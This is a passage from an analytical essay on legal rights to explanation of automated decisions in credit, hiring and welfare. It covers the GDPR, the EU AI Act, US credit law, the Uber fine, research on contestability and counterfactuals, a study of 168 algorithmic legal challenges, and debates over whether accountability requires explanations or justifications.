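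A clear description in plain words, as the EU court's standard requires, would help CK understand the assessment. But she would need something like the expert's list, with the formula, her own values and the other scores, to check whether the description was true.

### Three European rights to an explanation

CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble mentions an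 explanation of the particular decision, and academics argued for years about whether people had a right to one. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the ruling in CK's case largely ended that argument.

Rijo cites guidelines from European regulators that human involvement has to be more than a token review, so a company can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the EU court's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the company that uses it "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency can therefore owe someone an explanation even though another company refused her.

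SmarterArticles describes the other two rights, which are newer. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment (including the logic and risks of the automated part), a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

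Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 86 may have little effect until then.

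### Britain and the United States

Britain has loosened its rules. Rijo reports that Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and that companies may now generally make significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires companies to give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

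American credit law requires lenders to give specific factors for a refusal, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls this one of the most developed explanation regimes in the world, but points out that applicants can't use it to confirm that the lender calculated the ratio correctly. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders had to give specific reasons however complex their algorithms were. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the duty comes from statute and remains in force. California has its own rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

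### Uber's fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the fine concerned practices between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices but appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

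CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, explains that the suspensions counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them. "We removed you because your ratings were too low" might therefore have been an accurate explanation of an unlawful decision. A driver who wanted to complain would have found it more useful to know that nobody had looked at his case, although this doesn't explain how the software reached its decision.

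Enforcement can also be slow. In this case, more than 170 drivers complained through a human rights organisation in 2020, and the fine came about six years later.

### Recourse, justification and contestability

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information has to show a possibility of error serious enough to warrant a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. It also doesn't have to be an explanation. For example, it could help an applicant's case to know that the model was very uncertain about her.

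They separate contestability from recourse, which means being able to get a better decision in future. Both can start from the same explanation, such as "Model f would have approved this applicant if her account had been older than two years." If her account is new, she has recourse, because she can wait and apply again. If she opened it three years ago, the explanation shows her that the bank's records are wrong, and she can contest the refusal today.

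Recourse is cooperative, since the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and the bank tells her what to change. When she contests a decision, she suspects the bank made a mistake, and the bank may not want her to find it.

A third purpose is to justify the model as a whole. Huang and Grote think the bank and its developers carry the burden of proof, and that experts have to test the model because ordinary customers can't be expected to establish whether it is reliable. By contrast, someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself. A model that is right 95% of the time may be well justified as a whole, but an applicant can still argue that it got her case wrong.

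A counterfactual explanation can mislead even someone who only wants to know how to get a different decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who learns that a bank refused her loan because her account balance was too low. She will probably assume that any higher balance would be enough. But if the boundary between approvals and refusals is complicated, the model might approve her with £5,000 and refuse her with £6,000. The paper proposes adding to each explanation a card that states which conclusions are valid for that model.

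### Which errors can a counterfactual reveal?

Discrimination is the most promising case for using an explanation to contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine that a hiring model rejects an applicant named Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white with everything else the same. The second counterfactual is strong grounds for a complaint, but a program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the first. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the second even if it isn't the smallest change.

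A single counterfactual will rarely both help a person seek recourse and reveal discrimination, because the facts that help with recourse are ones he can change, such as his experience, while those that reveal discrimination are mostly ones he can't, such as his race or age. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to report could therefore tell Kenji the truth and still give him no grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this.

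Checking thoroughly for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With n yes-or-no features that should not matter, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to change one or more of them, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

Sometimes even the right counterfactual isn't enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit about employers' use of personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. His case relied on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test results. But he also had to connect his results to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant could receive the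 same counterfactual but have no such reports to support a challenge.

Counterfactuals are less useful when the model has learned a pattern that is generally right but doesn't fit the person, as with Huang and Grote's vegan patient.

Counterfactual explanations are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote's example is Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her approved, she can see that hers is already below it. If it tells her instead that she needed a larger deposit, she won't notice the mistake. It would be much easier for the bank to show her its record and ask if it is correct.

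### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set a higher standard than Huang and Grote. They want to know what evidence would give a bank reason to overturn a decision by its own principles. Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. In their notation, the correct decision is to approve if and only if

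p(x) > τ

where x is the applicant's true features, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those features repays, and τ is the bank's threshold, here 0.8. But the bank doesn't know p, and may not have the right x. It actually approves if and only if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the features in its records. The decision can therefore go wrong because of a bad estimate or a bad record. It can also be correct in this sense and still turn out badly for the applicant, because some people with a 70% chance of repaying would in fact have repaid.

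People often try to find bad estimates by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved an applicant if she had had £10 more in savings. Common sense suggests that two people this similar should get the same decision, so the bank must be wrong about one of them. But its mistake may be approving the person with £10 more, in which case it should refuse both.

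LIME can produce a similar conflict. In one of Freiesleben and colleagues' examples, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Suppose she asked for £10,000 and the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. Her real chance of repaying is 60%, and it would fall to 58% if she borrowed £11,000. If the model estimates 60% and 63%, it is wrong about the larger loan, but the refusal is still correct.

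Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such conflicts show only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases similar to the applicant's. Nearly every model does, so this is a weak reason to overturn a particular decision. Common sense can also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be almost identical, but only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule, such as "under 25 and renting", that nearly always leads to the same decision for similar applicants. The applicant might compare this with a rule of her own, such as "a very high salary is enough for a loan". This part of the argument is less convincing. If her rule were correct and she had a very high salary, the refusal would be wrong, and she wouldn't need an anchor to know it. But such rules usually have exceptions.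 As they point out, large debts can outweigh a high salary.

Their argument also leaves out discrimination, because they set ethical objections aside. If the model would have accepted Kenji had he been white, he has grounds for a complaint even if it accurately predicted how well he would do the job. So counterfactuals remain useful for discrimination complaints, where Huang and Grote found them most helpful.

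### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among the many equally good models that the bank could have trained, which might not all have refused the applicant. For a model picked at random from this set, the chance of being wrong about her is at least

θ = min(share of models that approve her, share of models that refuse her)

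Suppose 30 of 100 models approve her loan and 70 refuse it. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her.

She learns from this result that the decision depended partly on which of several equally good models the bank happened to keep, which seems a fair reason to ask for a person to look at her case. The result doesn't mean that there is at least a 30% chance that the bank was wrong to refuse her. If the refusal was correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the bank didn't use any of those. Even if all 100 models refuse her, they could all be making the same mistake.

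A second kind of evidence is a mistake in the recorded features. An applicant has a very good case if she can prove that her account is three years old and that the model approves people with her income and a three-year-old account, because the bank could reply only by questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues think people should be able to see the data the bank used about them and run the model on corrected values, so that they can show this.

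The third is evidence that wasn't among the model's inputs, such as the loan applicant's 15 years as a reliable customer of another bank. A professor who accuses a student of cheating can change his mind when she shows him her early drafts, but a model can't take account of information it has no input for. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions are as good as the available facts allow, adding more facts can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

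A bank rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade someone of how much it should count. Applicants also tend to mention only facts that help them, and the bank has to allow for that. Even so, it would be odd for the bank to ignore 15 years of repayments because the form had no box for them.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to express a point of view should cover new evidence, and that "meaningful information" could include a chance to test the model or be told how uncertain it was. They present this as a possible reading, which the EU court hasn't adopted. They accept that it would be expensive and might expose business secrets, but reply that a company that can't give people what they need to contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate them.

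### What 168 legal cases show

Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged decisions that involved an algorithm, on matters such as jobs, credit, housing and benefits. Stewart classed access to evidence as full if the challengers had the system's inputs and outputs and either its logic or enough comparable cases, and as partial if they had outputs or could infer patterns from overall data. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of these cases, 120 had finished.

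| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, an American regulator obtained a $365,000 settlement after it showed from the outputs of hiring software that the software was rejecting older applicants. In *State v. Loomis*, a man challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing but could not find out how the software weighed its inputs, and he lost.

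The quality of the explanation made hardly any difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94% of those who got a detailed explanation succeeded, compared with 92% of those who got a partial one and 94% of those who got none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

Stewart warns that these figures almost certainly reflect which cases end up in the sample. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. A strong case may also be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed, so the evidence need not have caused the success.

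Stewart's choice of cases adds to the problem. The regulators' actions in the study were settlements above $50,000, consent decrees and formal findings, nearly all of which count as successes by its own definition. Government agencies and well-funded campaign groups brought 85 of the 120 finished cases, and they had access to evidence in every one. Comparing only people who hired private lawyers avoids some of this problem, and the gap is just as large. If cases against online platforms are left out, all 17 with access succeeded, compared with one of eight without it, though these numbers are very small.

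The coding also has problems. Stewart classified all the cases alone and, in doubtful cases, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. A challenger could therefore be counted as having access because their case was strong. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how many cases failed, giving eight with access and ten without in one place, and seven and twelve in another.

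Stewart blames Section 230, an American law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, for all six failures with full access. On this view, people need both access to evidence and a law that recognises their claim. They surely do need such a law, but at least one of the six is a poor example. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the claim did not meet the requirements of an anti-terrorism law. It did not rule on Section 230, and the case ended before the plaintiffs could obtain evidence about the algorithm.

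The study's evidence is weakest on explanations. Nearly everyone with access to evidence succeeded, so a better explanation could have helped very few of them, and only 13 cases in that comparison lacked access. The study also leaves out people who never complained because nobody had told them why they had been turned down. It does give some support to the more modest claim that a detailed explanation is a poor substitute for being able to check the system.

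### Letting people question the model

If the main problem is that the bank chooses which counterfactual to report, one solution is to let the applicant choose. Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to change the model's inputs themselves, a limited number of times, and see what it would have decided. Kenji could test whether changing his race would change the decision, and Aisha could enter her real debts.

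The limit on queries is necessary because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. But it means applicants have to choose their queries well, and they may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to seeing a doctor about a headache. The patient knows her own life best, but the doctor knows which parts of it might matter. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could guide applicants in the same way. They also suggest publishing the features a model relies on most, so that applicants have somewhere to start.

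Case workers would add to the cost, and Huang and Grote do not settle how much is worth paying. They also worry that people who learn how a model works may adjust their applications to suit it, and that people who are already well off will be best able to do this.

Stewart makes a similar but much more detailed proposal, called "counterfactual interrogation". After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system and could make up to 50 queries. That would be enough to try every combination of five yes-or-no features, which takes 31 queries, but not of six, which takes 63. She could appeal if a change that shouldn't matter reversed the decision or moved her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. Smaller shifts would count if she was close to the threshold, or if three or more of them fitted a known pattern of discrimination.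 The company would then have to justify the difference.

In Stewart's example, Maria is 58 and scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This is enough for an appeal, and such evidence would be hard to find in any explanation the employer chose to give her.

It doesn't prove age discrimination, though. If Maria leaves the rest of her CV unchanged, she appears to have started her career about 20 years before she graduated, which is nearly as unrealistic as the 19-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The employer might also argue that a recent degree is relevant to the job. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference, and leaves this to whoever hears the appeal.

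Companies could also cheat by building a test version that ignores age and race while the real one still uses them. Stewart compares this to fraud in car emissions tests. The suggested remedy is for regulators to run unannounced tests with changes the company hasn't prepared for, and to penalise any company whose system treats test queries differently from real applications.

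## Does accountability require an explanation?

Stewart's plan to let applicants test a company's system would achieve little without a regulator that can detect and punish cheating. Similarly, when a bank refuses someone a loan and explains the decision with a list of factors, her chances of holding the bank to account depend on who else can see the list and what they can do about it.

A list of factors meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. It helps the bank explain itself to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, but it can't answer the forum's questions, contains no standard for judging the refusal, and doesn't expose the bank to consequences. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information. So although a forum may need transparency, he denies that it amounts to accountability. The forum doesn't have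 to impose the consequences itself. For instance, an ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, but can expose its waste so that parliament puts pressure on the minister.

Accountability in this sense always requires some explanation, because the definition includes the actor's duty to explain its conduct. The bank's conduct includes buying the model, testing it, setting the score that applicants need, and letting the model decide without a person involved. The bank could explain all of this without knowing how the model combined the applicant's income with the age of her account. The dispute is about whether the bank also owes her an explanation of how the model combined them, or owes her something else instead.

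### The case for a right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people with a measure it could not explain.

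Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation. In her view, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them when the rules are being written, to plan so that they meet the rules, and to challenge mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, whether or not the institution uses algorithms.

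She doesn't think these people usually need to know what motivated a decision, or how a model computed it. To plan, they need the rule and some causal facts about the world, such as what tends to make people repay loans. To object, they need the rule and the main reasons for it. Some employers, for example, use credit scores to judge trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who learns only that her credit score counted against her may not realise what the employer was using it to judge, or that it is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness.

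She gives the same reply to the suggestion that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough. Kyle Behm, whose case concerned employers' personality tests, heard about his low result from a friend. His father, a retired lawyer, thought it might be a sign of discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it.

Cost is the hardest problem for a requirement to explain decisions. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be useful only to people who can afford an expert, and giving everyone a personal explanation would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms, with free help from experts.

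Her best example is a system that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earns nothing for the other 13 and claims benefits. The system would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and might flag her benefits as overpaid. A one-sentence description of the method is enough to reveal the mistake, without investigating the motives of the officials who chose it.

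The example suits Vredenburgh's argument partly because the method was simple. For a large neural network, a general description of the rules has to come from the kind of approximation that Rudin criticises. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, but she treats explainability techniques as cheap and good enough, which seems optimistic given how often they produce conflicting explanations. Her argument is stronger when it concerns the reasons behind a rule, since a company that decided to use credit scores ought to know why it did.

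In 2018, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished rules that are too complex to follow from rules that people can follow but that make no sense to them. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives the example of a child-protection model that rates a child as high-risk because of a parent's shopping habits. A parent who learns this will want to know why anyone would use such a rule. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they chose the data, the target and the limits of the model.

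Lazar's argument concerns the whole community, not only the person affected by a decision. He thinks power over others is legitimate only if members of the community can determine that the right people are using it in the right way. They can't do this when those in power can't explain the systems they use. On this view, a government may owe an explanation even if none of the people it refused wants to complain.

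### Test results and proofs instead

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, treat explanation as one of three tools for accountability, alongside statistical evidence of performance and mathematical guarantees. They point out that explaining takes time. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is more valuable. People tend to demand an explanation only when a decision affects someone else, there is something to gain from finding an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. A surgeon's decision to postpone an important operation because of the phase of the moon would meet all three conditions.

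American law accepts some serious decisions without stated reasons. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. One argument for this is that jurors who expected to defend their verdict in public might prefer a popular verdict to a correct one. Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone has to pay, whatever its reasons for the design. Neither the jury nor the manufacturer is fully accountable by Bovens's definition, because neither has to justify what it did. But an injured customer may well prefer the money to an explanation of the design.

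In 2019, Alex John London defended a similar preference for results in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and London thinks a diagnostic system's accuracy in careful tests matters more than whether someone can explain its diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that statistical evidence can justify using a system, and add that some subtle discrimination shows up only in aggregate figures. But such evidence can't establish who was at fault in a particular case, or help a patient discover that the model was wrong about her.

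Mathematical guarantees can cover individual cases. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed in 2017 that organisations could prove they had followed a fixed procedure without revealing it. A bank would start by publishing

c = H(r, k)

where r is its lending rule, k is a secret random number, and H is a function that is practically impossible to reverse. It is also practically impossible to find another rule that gives the same c, so the bank can't secretly change the rule later. When it refuses an applicant whose data are x, it sends her a "zero-knowledge proof". With this she can confirm that the rule behind c really does give "refuse" for x, but she can't work out the rule.

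This would prevent the bank from making up a rule for her on the day. But the proof would be equally valid if the bank's rule were to refuse everyone who lives south of the river. The bank could also prove that its rule ignores addresses, but somebody would first have to think to ask for that. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider guarantees the gold standard when both the problem and the solution can be stated formally, but they think this is impossible in most cases.

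### Is there a general right at all?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to explanations is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Elanor Taylor has proposed judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

Cordasco and colleagues argue against the argument from self-advocacy. They hold that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is reliable and they can check it. But in some decisions nobody can list the criteria in advance, and the people deciding have to discover what matters as they go. Choosing the head of a new research institute might be an example. If the panel could use only considerations that a rejected candidate could verify, it would tend to choose worse. Cordasco and colleagues conclude that self-advocacy can't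 support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may require them in some settings.

This is a serious objection, because Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation for problems whose aims nobody has fully specified. If both papers are right, explanation has the greatest drawbacks in the cases where test results and proofs are least able to replace it. But those drawbacks may be small for data in tables, where readable models do well, and for the kinds of judgement that Spangher and colleagues' written criteria mostly captured. Vredenburgh could also reply that she asks only for the general rule and the main reasons. A panel can usually give its main reasons afterwards, even if it discovered them late.

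*The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes that giving reasons serves in law: it makes officials decide more carefully, helps people challenge decisions, treats those people as autonomous, and strengthens the authority of whoever gives the reasons. The paper argues that explanations of AI for the people affected are well suited only to the last purpose, since having to give explanations doesn't make a model decide more carefully, and a layperson may not understand a chart of its features. Such explanations could therefore increase trust in a system without improving its decisions or making them easier to challenge.

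The Dublin experiment, in which explanations made people less likely to appeal against a court's decision, gives this fear some support. But a bank's managers, unlike its model, do feel pressure. If they know that applicants will learn the main factors in each refusal, they may remove a factor they would be embarrassed to defend. *The Case Against Explainability* describes such effects on designers as possible but probably small, and reports no measurements of them.

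### When the bank chooses the explanation

The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings from adversarial ones in a talk that Jessica Hullman describes in a blog post. A hospital that wants its doctors to use a model well shares their interest in an accurate explanation. A company that has refused someone a loan may not share the applicant's interest in one, because it could help her change her application just enough to get a different result.

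The company doesn't have to lie, because it can choose SHAP's baseline, LIME's neighbourhood or the distance measure for a counterfactual. Suppose the applicant's postcode is among the top three factors in 90% of the explanations that the company could defend as faithful. If it tries n of them and they vary independently, its chance of finding at least one without the postcode is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% for 10 explanations and 88% for 20. Real explanations of the same decision are not independent, so the true chance would probably be lower, but the company needs only one.

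Von Luxburg concluded that trying to guarantee good explanations in adversarial settings has little value, and that laws promising them don't account for this problem. That may go too far, because a regulator could specify the explanation method and its settings before the company trains its model, so that the company couldn't pick the most flattering result. The company might still build a model that looks harmless under that method, and *The Case Against Explainability* cites several techniques for manipulating explanations. It would be safer for the applicant or the regulator to choose the questions, as Huang and Grote and Stewart propose.

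### A justification by facts and norms

Górski thinks a technical explanation would be inadequate even from an honest bank. He calls it a "regulatory fiction", because the bank can formally comply with the law while the customer learns nothing she can use. He wants the bank to give her a justification instead.

He compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges may reject an expert's opinion, though they rarely do, but they can't justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion. A bank that buys a credit score from an agency likewise shouldn't be able to justify a refusal merely by saying the score was too low. It should have to set out the applicant's income and debts, state its lending policy, and argue that the applicant doesn't meet it. This fits Bovens's definition well, because the bank has the duty to explain and the forum has a norm for judging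 the refusal.

A justification of this kind may have nothing to do with what caused the refusal. This matters less if the norm settles the case. Suppose the bank's policy is to refuse, without exception, everyone whose account is less than two years old. An applicant with a new account would be refused whatever the model computed, so she loses little by not knowing what it computed.

Now suppose the policy allows the bank to refuse people with new accounts but doesn't require it to. The bank refuses 30 of 100 such applicants who live north of the river and 70 of 100 otherwise similar applicants who live south of it. It could send all 100 refused applicants the same letter, with true facts, a real policy and a valid argument that the refusal was permissible. But having a new account can't explain why the bank refused one applicant and approved another, since both have one. Where they live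 might be part of the reason, and no single letter would show this. An auditor could discover the pattern by comparing the refusals with the approvals.

Judgements resemble the second case, because no rule settles them by itself. A justification can show that the verdict was within the range the norms allow, but something other than the norms determined where in that range it fell, and prejudice can influence that.

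Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods. Because the models sometimes invent facts, he wants to add logical rules that capture experts' knowledge. But a persuasive justification can mislead even if all its facts are true. A bank could check for this by asking the model to justify the opposite decision on the same file. If the approval letter is as convincing as the refusal letter, the applicant can't learn much from either about why she was refused.

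The justification is still useful, because an applicant can answer an argument more easily than a list of weights. But someone with access to many decisions also has to investigate their causes. Górski reads the right to explanation broadly enough to include both.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk also prefers justification to technical explanation, but she wants governments to justify the whole system to the public. They could defend an individual verdict, the rule behind it, what the system optimises, the quality of its training, or its effects on different groups. Counterfactuals and technical disclosures mostly cover the verdict and the rule. Pamuk thinks citizens need the other three to judge how officials use their power.

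She argues that an explanation can even increase that power. In March 2025, the US State Department announced a "Catch and Revoke" policy, which uses an AI tool to review foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Suppose a student learns that she would have kept her visa if she had left out two phrases. Other students could then avoid those phrases, but the government would have gained control over what they say without having to defend the policy.

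Pamuk's main success story is from 2020, when the British government cancelled A-level exams, which decide many university places, because of Covid-19. It used an algorithm to predict grades instead. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm had broken no law, so a forum that applied only legal standards would have found nothing to condemn.

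She credits the government's account of its aims, which allowed people to trace the unfair pattern to particular choices. This is plausible, but students could also compare their grades with what they had expected, and the results alone may have been enough to make them angry.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that estimates a child's risk of maltreatment. It shared much of its data and methods and asked outsiders to evaluate the tool. Researchers still disagree about the tool. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, while others found racial disparities in its scores. Staff had partly corrected these disparities because they didn't trust the scores. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that people can see inside a system without knowing how it works, and that openness achieves little if they can't act on what they see. Pamuk adds that openness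 of this kind mainly empowers experts. The county never publicly defended its aims and trade-offs to the families most affected.

Her remedy needs an engaged public and effective ways to punish officials, as she admits. It also offers little to a mother whose own child has the wrong score. The mother may think the system is fair overall and still need someone to review her case.

### Can a person answer for what nobody can state?

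All these proposals concern things people can put into words. The neonatal nurse can state only part of the basis for "he looks wrong", and parts of a model's basis may be just as hard to state. The hospital can still be accountable for acting on a warning from either the nurse or the model, because it can explain its own conduct to a forum. It can say whose warnings it acts on, how often they have been right, and what harm an unnecessary test does. The nurse can answer for her conduct too. A doctor can ask what she saw and whether she took the boy's temperature, a colleague can examine him, and the hospital can retrain her if she keeps raising false alarms.

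An answerable person can therefore make up for some of what a statement leaves out, but this works much better for judgements whose mistakes come to light. Blood tests soon show whether the babies the nurse worried about were infected, and a sick baby she overlooked will usually get worse. A bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose a loan officer refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the other 800 default. That 5% default rate is no evidence of whether the 200 would have repaid. The bank could lend to 20 of those 200, chosen at random, and see how many repay, but this would give only a rough estimate and might cost it money. Without such a test, a loan officer who claims to have a feel for people deserves much less trust than the nurse.

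The person also needs real control over the verdict. A clerk who has eight hours to confirm 480 refusals has one minute for each. If the bank names him as responsible, he will take the blame for decisions he had no real chance to make. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The managers who bought the model and set his workload had more control, so a forum should question them first.

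A good record is also little comfort to someone harmed by a mistake. If the nurse overlooks an infection, her past successes don't explain to the boy's parents why she missed it. But she can answer their questions, even if she sometimes has to say she doesn't know, and the hospital can apologise, pay compensation and change its practice. If software made the mistake, the hospital has to provide someone who can answer the parents' questions. That person doesn't need to reconstruct the software's calculation, but must be able to consider facts it lacked and overrule it.

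Whether an unexplained judgement can be defended also depends on what it is allowed to decide. In Allegheny County, staff combine the tool's score with their own judgement to choose which families an investigator should visit. A score or hunch that nobody can fully explain is much easier to defend at that stage than as grounds for taking a child away, because the investigator can then look for facts that the parents can see and dispute.
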